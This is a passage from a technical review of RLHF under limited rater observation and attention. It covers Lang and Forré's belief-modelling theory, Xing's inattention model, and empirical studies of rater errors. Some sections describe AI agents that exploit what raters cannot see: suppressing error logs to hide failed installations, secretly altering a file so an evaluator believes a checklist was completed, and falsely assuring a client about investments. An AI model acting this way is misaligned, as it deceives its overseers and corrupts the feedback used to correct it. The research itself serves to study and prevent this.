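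The derivation of G_obs also requires each course of events to produce one fixed observation. If a rater instead opens the agent's files in a random tenth of cases, the choice frequencies mix the choices she makes with and without the files, and inverting the Bradley–Terry formula no longer gives her average valuation. The theorem's arithmetic still holds for any policy that raises J_obs while lowering J. But the paper does not show that standard RLHF maximises J_obs under random spot checks, so the theorem cannot be used to predict their effect.

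Lang and colleagues also assume that the rater's belief stays the same while the policy changes. If the rater instead knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J, because her overestimates and underestimates would cancel out on average. For example, if she knew that the assistant always tries CUDA with errors suppressed, she would read every log without errors as a failure, and concealment would no longer be rewarded. They call this case unrealistic. The fixed-belief assumption fits a contractor who judges each log once and never learns what really happened, but it fits less well for someone who later uses the software, discovers the missing package and becomes more suspicious.

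In the model, the rater's observation depends on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. This leaves out agents that tell the rater what they did, such as the asset manager the paper mentions, which assures its client that the investments are growing when they are not. One could include such reports by treating them as part of the state, much as the CUDA example treats hidden and visible failures as different states. The belief B would then have to describe how much the rater trusts the agent's account, and the paper has no data on that.

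Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite a related experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024). A language model altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then believed that a checklist had been completed. The experiment shows that a language model can exploit what an evaluator doesn't see, but because this evaluator was also simulated, it doesn't show how often a human rater would miss such a change.

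### What a developer can recover from known beliefs

Standard RLHF goes wrong here partly because it interprets the rater's choices without accounting for her beliefs, B. A developer who knew B could use it to look for rewards that reproduce her choices. Those choices would reveal V up to a constant, and the developer would then have to infer G from V.

That step can fail. Suppose that G′ is some pattern of changes to the returns that averages to zero under the rater's belief for every observation:

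Σ_s B(s | o) G′(s) = 0 for every o

Adding G′ to the true return doesn't change any V(o), so the rater's choices stay the same too. Lang and colleagues prove that these choices determine the true return up to a constant and changes of this kind. The model assumes that the true return comes from rewards attached to individual states, so only changes that could also come from such rewards count. Lang and colleagues call the set of these changes the ambiguity.

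When several courses of events always produce the same observation, knowing the rater's beliefs is never enough to remove the ambiguity about their returns. The CUDA example has eight courses of events and only five logs, so there are more unknown returns than valuations to infer them from. Only the assumption that returns are sums of state rewards can reduce the ambiguity further.

In the NumPy example, that assumption is enough. Two of the logs show a failed NumPy installation, one with Python installed first and one without. Both are unambiguous, so the difference between their returns gives the value of Python, and therefore the return for stopping after Python. The rater values the quiet log as a mixture of that return and the return for a silent NumPy success. If the rater gives NumPy a 10% chance (p_D = 0.1), the quiet log appears to be worth only 0.5 more than Python alone. A developer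 who knows this probability can divide 0.5 by 0.1 to recover NumPy's true value of 5.

The CUDA example doesn't allow this, because a successful installation produces the same log with or without error suppression. We can infer only an average of the rewards for the two kinds of success from the rater's choices. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely when she sees that log. Both true rewards are 10, but rewards of 11 for a success with errors suppressed and 9 for an ordinary success would produce the same choices. At p = 0.5 and r = 1, that small change is enough to make suppressing errors look better than keeping the normal log, by 3.5 to 3.

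Random observations can sometimes help. Lang and colleagues show that if the observations are noisy versions of what happened, and the noise doesn't erase any distinction between courses of events, the choices of an ideal Bayesian rater determine the return. This holds even if the developer doesn't know which observation the rater saw.

### The simulated test

Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that has access to the rater's beliefs. They gave both methods a simulated rater's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct courses of events, fitted a reward for each state, and computed the best policy for those rewards. The penalty r was 1 throughout.

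| Example | Chance of success | Rater's belief | Standard RLHF | RLHF with known beliefs | Truly best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | p_H = 0.5 | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Normal log |
| CUDA | 0.1 | p_H = 0.9 | Normal log | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 0.5 | p_D = 0.9 | Stop | Default log | Default log |
| NumPy | 0.5 | p_D = 0.1 | Verbose log | Default log | Default log |

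Using knowledge of the rater's beliefs led to the best action in three of the four settings, while standard RLHF never did. The one failure was in a CUDA setting and comes from the ambiguity in that example. The other CUDA setting is ambiguous too, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck. Only the two NumPy results therefore support the method, and both come from an example where it should work in theory. All ten training runs in each setting gave the same policy, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the choice data contain no sampling noise.

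Using the rater's beliefs can do harm where ambiguity remains. The paper gives a case in which some returns that fit the rater's choices lead to worse policies than maximising J_obs. A developer would need either a further reason to pick a safe return from those that fit, or a policy cautious enough to do acceptably under all of them.

The method also requires the developer to model the rater's beliefs correctly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in B causes an at most proportional error in the inferred return. The constant of proportionality can be large, though, and the method is most fragile where the rater's judgment carries the least information about the value being inferred. In the NumPy example, suppose p_D is 0.1 but the developer assumes 0.15. Dividing 0.5 by 0.15 gives NumPy a value of about 3.3, which is less than the 4 that the rater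 assigns to a success with a verbose log, so an error of five percentage points makes training choose verbose logging again. With p_D = 0.9, the developer could assume any value and still arrive at the default installation.

### Beliefs about features

Nobody has a probability for every possible history of a computer system, and no developer could write them all down. Lang and Forré therefore replace beliefs about whole histories with beliefs about features, the general properties that matter to the rater. Each history has each feature to some true degree, which may differ from the degree the rater believes. Her valuation is the sum of the believed degrees, each multiplied by how much she likes or dislikes the feature. The true return is the same sum calculated with the true degrees.

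This also covers raters who have all the material but misunderstand it. In one example, a rater reads blocks of code with four relevant features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability, but she notices none in any of the blocks, so her judgments carry no information about how much she minds vulnerabilities. A return function that rewards them fits her feedback as well as the true one does.

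The remedy is to add a block whose vulnerability she does notice, which shows the developer how she would have judged the one she missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she scores this block at −7 and the block with the unnoticed vulnerability at 3, and believes that they differ only in the vulnerability. The developer can infer that a vulnerability lowers her score by 10. If the developer also knows that the other block contains one, the developer can correct its score from 3 to −7, even though she still hasn't noticed the problem.

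Lang and Forré prove that this works whenever the true features of every possible course of events are a weighted combination of the features the rater believes she sees in her observations. To meet this condition, she must sometimes believe that a bad feature is present if it can ever occur. This is much weaker than requiring her to catch every instance, but the condition fails if she never recognises the problem. A rater with no training in security may never recognise a security problem, however many blocks she reads.

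In this example, the developer had to know about the vulnerability that the rater missed, because modelling the rater's beliefs cannot reveal it. Such modelling can only combine facts from elsewhere with the rater's evidence about what matters, so it is useful when the developer can detect a flaw but doesn't know how heavily to weigh it.

A developer doesn't need to know exactly which features the rater uses. Lang and Forré say that one belief model covers another if, whatever the rater's values are, it can represent both the true returns and the feedback those values would produce. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, any rewards in it that fit the feedback give the true return. However, a broader model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. In their worked example, the rater can't distinguish some situations from their mirror images. The return is ambiguous if the model allows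 mirror images to have different rewards, but can be recovered if the model requires those rewards to be equal.

For practical use, Lang and Forré propose taking the features from the internal activations of a large language model. Interpretability research has found that many human concepts correspond to directions in these activations. The developer would need two versions of the model, one that represents what happened and one that represents what the rater believes. The developer would train a linear layer to predict the rater's feedback from the second version's activations, then apply that layer to the first version's activations. Lang and Forré tested none of this, and they call building the second version the most speculative part.

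They suggest three ways to build it. If the rater lacks information that nobody could infer from the observation, the developer can give the same model only what she saw. If she lacks understanding, the developer could prompt the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version from its training. Prompting might change what the model writes without changing what it represents internally. Lang and Forré cite research in which a model's activations still revealed whether a statement was true when the model's output was false. If the activations represented the vulnerability in code the rater had approved, the linear layer could learn from her approval that vulnerabilities are good.

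## What does a rushed judgment measure?

Lang and colleagues model a rater who makes full use of whatever she sees, but real raters often don't. Someone who has the whole report and the skill to check it may still choose after reading one paragraph. Xing models this kind of rater. The real difference in quality affects her choice only in proportion to her attention, and her choice also depends on things that sway her without any checking.

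### A default plus a scaled-down difference

In the model, the log-odds that she chooses the first answer over the second are

ℓ = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the real difference in quality, which is the difference she would act on after taking in everything relevant. The attention multiplier β ≥ 0 sets how strongly Δ affects her choice. The default η covers influences that don't depend on Δ, such as the order of the answers on the screen, a familiar format, or an expectation she had before reading. Each comparison can have its own η and β.

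Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain answer is 1 point better than a polished one, and that polish gives the other answer a default advantage of 0.5. With β = 1, the log-odds for the plain answer are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and 62% of raters choose it. If a shorter deadline cuts β to 0.3, the log-odds fall to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and only 45% choose it. Polish now decides the majority because raters notice less of the real difference in quality, even though their liking for polish hasn't changed.

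The formula is based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people decide how much to find out before they choose, given that finding out takes effort. The rater maximises the expected value of her choice minus κ times the information she takes in, where κ is the effort needed per unit of information. For given evidence, her log-odds of choosing the first answer are then α + (u₁ − u₂)/κ, where u₁ and u₂ are the values to her of choosing each answer and α reflects how often she picks the first answer overall. The multiplier β is therefore 1/κ, so doubling κ halves β. Doubling what she gains from a correct choice would double the effect of the difference between the answers, so in theory a bonus for accuracy should help in the same way as making the answers easier to check.

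This derivation holds for one particular state of the evidence, and only if the rater has some chance of making either choice. Xing assumes, without deriving it, that ordinary labels follow the same form, so whether real raters behave this way is an empirical question.

Inattention alone does not necessarily change the ranking. If β is the same for every comparison and there are no defaults, the fitted scores are the real values multiplied by β. The order is still correct but the gaps are smaller, which affects the policy as a weaker reward would.

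Defaults can do more damage without worsening the model's fit. If raters give every answer with bullet points an extra 0.3, a Bradley–Terry model can match their choices perfectly by adding 0.3 to the score of each such answer. The reward model then ranks a worse answer with bullet points above a better one without them whenever this bonus exceeds the part of the real difference that raters noticed.

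### Close answers and hidden differences

Two different comparisons can produce the same votes. In one, raters carefully read two competent translations (β = 1), and one is better by only 0.2 points. In the other, they skim two summaries of a contract (β = 0.05), and one is worse by 4 points because it leaves out the termination clause. Without defaults, the log-odds are 0.2 in both cases, so about 55% of raters choose the better answer. A Bradley–Terry model infers a difference of 0.2 both times, which is correct for the translations but understates the difference between the summaries by a factor of 20.

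Xing describes the first comparison as hard because the two responses are close in quality, and the second as hard because a flaw is hidden. The distinction matters most when the hidden flaw is dangerous, and Xing recommends being especially suspicious when raters split almost evenly on a pair that bears on safety.

When β is zero and there is no default, the label is a coin flip and contains no information about quality. But the ordinary Bradley–Terry model treats near-even comparisons as the most informative, because that is where a small change in the difference changes the choice probability most. A developer who therefore collects more labels for near-even pairs could spend much of the budget on differences that raters aren't noticing.

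### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can distort a reward model even when most raters choose correctly on every pair. Xing's example has no defaults and three answers, A, B and C, with real values of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, for a small positive ε. The table uses ε = 0.1.

| Comparison | Real difference | β | Log-odds | Actual share choosing the better answer | Share the fitted scores predict |
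|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52% | 48% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52% | 57% |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 58% |

Here, the rater's attention depends on which two answers are being compared, rather than on each answer separately. For example, B and C might be two versions of the same program, with one extra line in C that obviously fails. The difference is easy to see side by side. If A solves the problem in another way, comparing it with B or C means working through both programs.

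No set of scores can reproduce these log-odds. If A is 0.1 above B and B is 0.5 above C, then A has to be 0.6 above C, but in the raters' choices A is only 0.1 above C. Xing proves that an exact fit exists only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. Here, the loop from A to B to C and back to A sums to 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5.

Developers can still fit scores to such data, and the best fit again makes each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. For small log-odds, the probability of a win is about 1/2 + ℓ/4, so matching wins amounts to matching sums of log-odds. With C's score set to 0 and equal numbers of labels for each pair, the conditions for A and B are

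(r_A − r_B) + r_A = ε + ε

(r_B − r_A) + r_B = −ε + 5ε

The solution is r_A = 8ε/3 and r_B = 10ε/3, so B ranks first, although most raters prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. B beats C so often that its average share of wins is higher than A's, and the scores follow that average, according to the Borda count theorem. According to Xing, the order is still wrong at ε = 0.4, where 60% of raters choose A over each of the others and 88% choose B over C.

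Training on the majority choice for each pair would help here, unlike in the earlier example with the polished wrong answer, but only with many raters. At ε = 0.1, each pair would need roughly 70 raters before reward models trained on majority choices ranked A first. With three raters per pair, the majority would pick A over B about 54% of the time and B over C about 68% of the time, and the reward models would still rank B first.

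### Why more labels cannot separate the parts

Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of ℓ. It doesn't reveal how much of ℓ comes from quality, attention or the default, because the labels depend only on the total. Xing shows that any real values and any multipliers can fit the data if the defaults are free to vary. One simply sets the default for each pair to

η = ℓ − βΔ

In the example with ε = 0.1, suppose C is really the best answer, the values of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 0.1 throughout. Defaults of 0.2 for A over B, 0.3 for A over C and 0.6 for B over C reproduce the choices exactly. Without defaults, the majorities would show which answer in each pair is better, but any real values in the right order would still fit, because a larger difference with a smaller multiplier gives the same log-odds. A more flexible reward model would have the same ambiguity, since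 the labels fit each explanation equally well.

The result depends on letting η and β vary freely from pair to pair. Suppose instead that there are no defaults and that the attention multiplier varies between raters but not between comparisons. If several raters judge the same pairs often enough, the ratios of their log-odds give their relative attention, and the real differences can be recovered up to a common scale. This assumption is convenient but hard to believe for comparisons like those in the table, where the same rater notices one difference easily and has to work to find another. A developer would need outside evidence to know when the assumption is close enough to the truth.

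Even under the most favourable conditions, low attention is expensive. Suppose that there is no default, that β is known, and that the real difference is either +δ or −δ. Xing proves that to tell which, with at most a probability α of getting it wrong, a developer needs at least

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

labels. For δ = 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, that is at least 13 labels when β = 1 and at least 1,296 when β = 0.1. A tenth of the attention therefore requires about a hundred times as many labels. Choosing the pairs adaptively doesn't avoid the problem, because another of Xing's bounds limits what any method can learn by the total information in the labels, and each label's share of it also scales with β².

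This formula also gives a rough test of whether rushing yields more information about quality. When attention is low, the total information is roughly proportional to the number of labels times β². A company that halves the time per comparison gets twice as many labels from the same hours, so it gains information only if β stays above about 71% of its former value. This calculation leaves out defaults, which don't average out.

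### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

If attention varies between pairs, real votes should contain loops that no set of scores can reproduce. Xing looked for these loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Xing started with 57,477 comparisons among 64 models, then removed ties and kept connected pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

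The analysis splits the variation in the log-odds into a part that a set of scores can match and a cyclic remainder, which was 4.2% of the total. Random variation in votes also creates some cycles, so Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate 2,000 sets of votes in which any cycles came from chance. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and was at least as high as the observed share in only 0.8% of them (p = 0.008).

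This is reasonable evidence that a single score per model doesn't fully explain the votes, but the misfit is tiny. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and perhaps 0.0013 after a correction for noise. The finding also depends on the treatment of ties, which made up 31% of the comparisons. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model, the p-value rose to 0.06, and when pairs with fewer votes were included, the excess was no longer statistically significant.

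Attention is also just one possible cause of the loops. Each log-odds value averages over many prompts and voters, and the website chose which models to pair. If one model wrote better code and another better poems, and different pairs got different prompts, loops could appear even if every voter had checked everything. Xing accepts this and calls the result consistent with the attention model, not unique evidence for it.

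Finding no loops wouldn't have been reassuring either, because a preference for polish creates none if it adds the same amount to an answer's score in every comparison. The test therefore can't detect the kind of default that a reward model learns most easily.

### Response time as a second measurement

A developer cannot separate attention from quality using the labels alone, and so needs another measurement of how the rater reached her choice. Response time is the easiest to obtain. Xing points out that annotation platforms typically record it already and could release it.

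Xing reanalysed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the real difference on every trial, which is never the case when people compare chatbot answers.

The same difference affected some people's choices much more strongly than others'. The slope that plays the role of β ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. By the β² rule, the second participant's choice between two nearly equal bars would contain about 36 times as much information about the difference as the first's. The slope reflects eyesight and effort as well as attention.

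Response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when the difference between them was largest. A single choice contained 0.33 bits about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about how much better it was. The response time contained 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, which is small but far more than the choice did. People also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer, though they may have looked at it longer because they were already leaning towards it.

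However, the experiment doesn't test the case that matters most for preference labels. A larger difference between the angles was always easier to see, so no trial had a large difference that was hidden. Response time could separate close comparisons from obvious ones, but the data don't show that it can separate close comparisons from ones with a large but hidden difference. A rater who misses the omitted termination clause may choose as quickly as someone who finds the choice obvious, because nothing prompts her to look further. A slow response is ambiguous too, since it could mean that the answers were close or that she opened the contract and checked.

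*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to train a reward model. Its method sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the model to give larger score differences to the faster ones. It compares times only within groups, such as one rater's labels, because response times are noisy and depend on the rater's general speed and the complexity of the task. In tests on artificial data, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. A control with shuffled response times indicated that the gain came from the times themselves.

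But the response times in those tests were simulated, assuming that stronger preferences produce faster choices. For the language-model experiment, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators to indicate preference strength instead. Their results show that the method can exploit a link between speed and preference strength where one exists, but not that one exists among paid raters. If a rater is fastest on the comparisons she doesn't check, the method would treat her least careful labels as her strongest preferences.

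A record of her clicks might resolve some of this by showing whether she opened the source. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected such records from 32 trained annotators who made 4,200 judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers gave language models up to eight examples of one person's judgments and asked them to predict that person's other choices. Adding clicks and viewing times to the examples lowered average accuracy from 48.9% to 45.7% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 49.2% on helpfulness. Adding the annotators' spoken explanations, recorded afterwards while they watched a replay of their work, raised accuracy to 50.5% on harmlessness and 53.7% on helpfulness. The explanations took about five times as long to collect.

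He and colleagues suspect that the format, a raw list of events, was part of the problem, and that summaries such as total viewing time might work better. They were also testing something different from what Xing needs. Even if a click log doesn't help a language model predict a person's taste, it can still show that the person never scrolled to the end of an answer.

Their annotators could also choose "neutral", and did so in 43.9% of harmlessness judgments and 31.1% of helpfulness judgments. A forced choice would have turned all of these into preferences. Choosing "neutral" was partly a personal habit, so it does not necessarily mean that two answers were close. Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often chose it in one also tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.73).

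### What happens when raters work against the clock

Contract workers had deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing answers from Google's chatbot Bard, according to documents that Bloomberg obtained in 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Six of the workers said their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex as Google competed with OpenAI. They assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise in them. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* adds that some reportedly earned as little as $14 an hour.

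Pay was higher in a later programme. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* describes "super raters" who evaluated and rewrote answers from Google's Gemini and AI Overviews. The first earned $28 to $32 an hour, but their employer, GlobalLogic, later brought in workers through contractors at $18 to $22. Like the Guardian's interview with the rater who felt rushed over chemotherapy answers, these reports don't measure label quality, so they can't show how far deadlines lowered β.

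Research on other kinds of annotation, which James (2026) reviews in *Counting on Consensus* without adding new measurements, gives some idea of what deadlines do. One cited study found that when people classified images, strict limits on viewing time lowered both their performance and their satisfaction. Others linked tight deadlines to superficial judgments, and long sessions without breaks to fatigue and more variable responses. James also notes that flat pay per item rewards speed, because slower and more careful workers earn less per hour.

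In Xing's terms, deadlines could raise agreement between raters by making them all fall back on the same cue, such as length, while fatigue could lower it by making their responses more erratic. James warns that deadlines may inflate agreement "for the wrong reasons". Agreement is therefore a poor way to monitor whether raters have enough time.

The largest experiment here complicates the idea that slower work is better. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented each figure as an AI's suggestion, but they had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves. Every item had a right answer, unlike in most preference rating.

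The time people spent was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation below 0.04. They took 55 seconds on average whether they were right or wrong. But when Beck and colleagues ran a regression on the same data, dividing people into four groups by time spent and adjusting for factors such as age and attitudes to AI, those who took longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. The paper doesn't establish why the two results differ. A simple correlation can miss a relationship that isn't a straight line, and a few people who left the page open could also obscure it.

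Neither result shows what a deadline would do, because the workers chose their own pace. Skilled people may work quickly and confused people slowly, which could hide a benefit of extra time. The type of error mattered much more than the time workers spent. Workers caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to recognise. More time would probably do little for someone who doesn't understand those rules.

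People needed nearly a minute to check one number against a table already on the screen. At that rate, checking an answer with ten such claims would take about nine minutes, well over the three-minute deadline, without counting the search for sources.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether paying for accuracy raises attention. They offered half the workers a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, for ranking in the top 10% for accuracy. The bonus made no meaningful difference. The workers may already have been trying their best, or the bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to matter. Either way, this experiment doesn't support the simple version of rational inattention, which predicts that a higher payoff increases attention.

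### Satisficing, fatigue and stress

Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and this small amount of extra work led them to reject fewer figures. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy barely changed (68%, against 66% in the other group, with no significant difference in the regression). Survey researchers call this satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer that takes little effort. In Xing's formula, the effect looks more like a change in η than in β, because it pushed choices in one direction, towards accepting the figure. Trust in AI had a similar effect, as people with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors.

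In a preference task, a satisficing rater might pick the first answer that seems good enough. If the developer randomises the order, the advantage of coming first cancels out over many labels, but the votes still end up closer to even, which makes the real difference between the answers look smaller. Randomising doesn't help when the rater settles for whichever answer looks more polished, because that answer looks more polished in either position.

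*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many preference labels may not reflect any preference. It draws on survey research from the 1960s in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave nearly random answers, apparently because they had no settled opinion. The paper proposes several checks, including repeating items in different sessions to find people without stable opinions, and varying the order to detect satisficing, where people settle for a good-enough answer to save effort.

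They also measured inconsistency in two existing datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that the inconsistent ratings leaned in one direction and did not just add noise. Removing any group of annotators would overturn some close majorities, though, so 18.6% isn't an estimate of how many labels were wrong. The analysis also doesn't show that haste caused the inconsistency. They argue that time pressure leads to snap judgments, but they didn't measure this.

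Consistency checks also miss mistakes that a rater makes every time. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a repeat test, even if the developer meant something else. A rater who never checks the facts will also pass.

Stress may also affect raters' judgments, but this is so far only a hypothesis. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer different answers, such as those that offer quick, strong emotional validation. The paper models the rater's state as hidden context. If strain is common and tends to push choices the same way, its effect doesn't average out, even if each rater's state is independent of the others'. Shared conditions, such as shift patterns or distressing material, would also make raters' errors correlated, so a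 thousand labels would contain less information than a thousand independent ones.

The argument is statistically sound, but its premise has little direct support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from people who rank chatbot answers. They suggest that some workers may move between the two kinds of task and carry the strain with them. They report no measured effect of stress on preference labels, but offer five predictions and a plan for an audit that would, among other things, look for the emotional style in the outputs of publicly available models. Finding that style wouldn't show that stressed raters caused it, since calm raters may also like validation. Tracing it to stress would require records of each rater's workload, breaks and earlier tasks, which preference datasets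 usually lack.

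## How often do raters accept errors they lack the knowledge or means to check?

Suppose a rater compares two answers that give different doses of the same drug, and she can't look the dose up. If she doesn't know which is right, she may guess, or she may choose the answer that sounds surer or cites more sources. She may also misremember the dose and pick the wrong answer with complete confidence. All three mistakes can produce the same wrong label, but only guessing is equally likely to favour either answer.

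Researchers have measured how often people accept errors they can't check in medicine, programming and everyday writing, mostly using answers from language models released in 2023 or earlier. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often current models are wrong. They do show what people overlook, although newer models' errors may be easier or harder to spot.

### Lay people judging medical answers

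In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 medical questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians rated whether each AI answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no). Based on these ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

They then selected 30 answers of each kind and 30 written by doctors. Each of 96 online participants read ten of these answers, chosen at random, without knowing who had written them.

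| Answer | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

If the low-accuracy answers count as wrong, the false positive rate was 87%, compared with about 50% if participants had guessed at random. Participants believed most of what they read, and their acceptance rate was only eight percentage points higher for answers that physicians had judged more accurate. They also found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' answers, which may partly explain why they believed so many.

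The 87% needs careful interpretation, though, because an answer that got three maybes and one yes counted as low accuracy, so this group could include answers that no physician had called wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers as significantly less accurate than the doctors' answers, while six others who didn't know saw no significant difference. The experiment is good evidence that lay people miss much of what physicians object to, but weaker evidence about how often they would accept a plainly false answer.

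### Programmers who could run the code

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave their participants much better means of checking. Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, judged pairs of answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. One answer in each pair came from a person on the site and the other from the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. The programmers could search the web, read documentation and run code, but couldn't consult Stack Overflow or put the question to ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, or roughly two minutes per answer.

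Participants failed to recognise wrong ChatGPT answers 39% of the time. The gap between this figure and the 87% in the medical experiment may not be due to their tools, because the two groups also differed in training and the researchers defined a wrong answer differently.

Every participant ran code from at least one answer, but running code doesn't expose every kind of error. In a larger sample of 517 ChatGPT answers, misunderstandings of the question or its concepts (54%) were about twice as common as errors in the code (28%). A program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. Participants also often missed errors when checking took more work, such as reading long documentation.

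In later interviews, seven of the twelve said that thorough, logical-sounding explanations had convinced them that a wrong answer was right. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Yet Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between participants' knowledge of the topic and whether they missed the error. A sample of twelve could easily be too small to show one. Participants could also skip questions on unfamiliar topics, which would have removed the cases where ignorance mattered most.

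The programmers in the paper's experiment preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons and rated the human answers as more correct, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21 for ChatGPT's. They also identified the ChatGPT answer 81% of the time. When they preferred the ChatGPT answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. That is higher than the 63% of ChatGPT answers in the experiment that were wrong (five of eight), but with so few questions the difference means little. So people with some skill and the right tools favoured the better source overall, but still accepted about two in five of the wrong answers.

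### Measured and self-declared expertise

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares crowdworkers' and experts' judgments of whether replies in supportive conversations showed empathy. In one dataset, the median expert considered some of the replies dismissive. In 48% of these conversations, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way.

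The 48% includes every conversation in which at least one crowdworker dissented, so it is higher than a typical crowdworker's error rate. If three crowdworkers had judged each conversation independently, each would have needed to make this mistake only about 20% of the time to produce that figure. No outside fact settles whether a reply is dismissive, so the experts' agreement has to stand in for the right answer, and people with similar training may agree partly because of that training. Even so, a reward model fitted to the crowdworkers' labels would sometimes learn to treat a reply as kind when every expert would mark it down.

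Asking raters whether they are experts may not be a reliable way to find experts. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators judged whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the other crowdworkers. Local students with a background in linguistics reached 80.8%, although English was their second language and the crowdworkers' first. The paper's explanation is that Prolific, the recruitment platform, probably hadn't made clear that "English language" expertise meant linguistics. The crowdworkers may also have paid less attention than the students, so the gap may not be due entirely to knowledge.

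### Confidence, length and citations

A rater who can't check an answer still has to choose on some basis. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what crowdworkers relied on when judging news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group marked which of ten types of error each text contained, and another gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5.

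These raters were paying attention. When the researchers slipped in a text written for a different prompt, the raters scored it below the text beside it more than 97% of the time. But factual errors that the first group had marked lowered the second group's scores far less than a refusal to answer did. So some of the loss occurs even with errors that other crowdworkers could spot.

To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. They then checked 300 texts themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers underreported factual errors, more so in authoritative texts and less so in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they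 made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations weren't strictly unbiased, but only large errors in those annotations could explain the opposite results.

Visible features of a text can sometimes help raters judge its accuracy. Hosking and colleagues also varied how complex the language was, and by their own count the more complex texts contained fewer factual errors. The crowdworkers' estimates barely changed with complexity. Raters in this experiment would have done better if they had trusted complex language, although those who trusted a confident tone did worse.

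Citations are a more interesting case because they give a reader the means to check. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks from people who compared answers by two anonymous models, most of which could search the web. To see what went with winning, they added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of choosing A over B = r_A − r_B + γ(x_A − x_B)

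Here x is a feature such as length, and γ measures how strongly an increase in x is associated with winning votes. The researchers put the features on a common scale, so a unit of x is not a single word or citation.

| Feature of the answer | γ |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 |
| Cited claims that the source supports | 0.29 |
| Cited claims to which the source is irrelevant | 0.27 |
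| Cited claims that the source contradicts | No significant effect |

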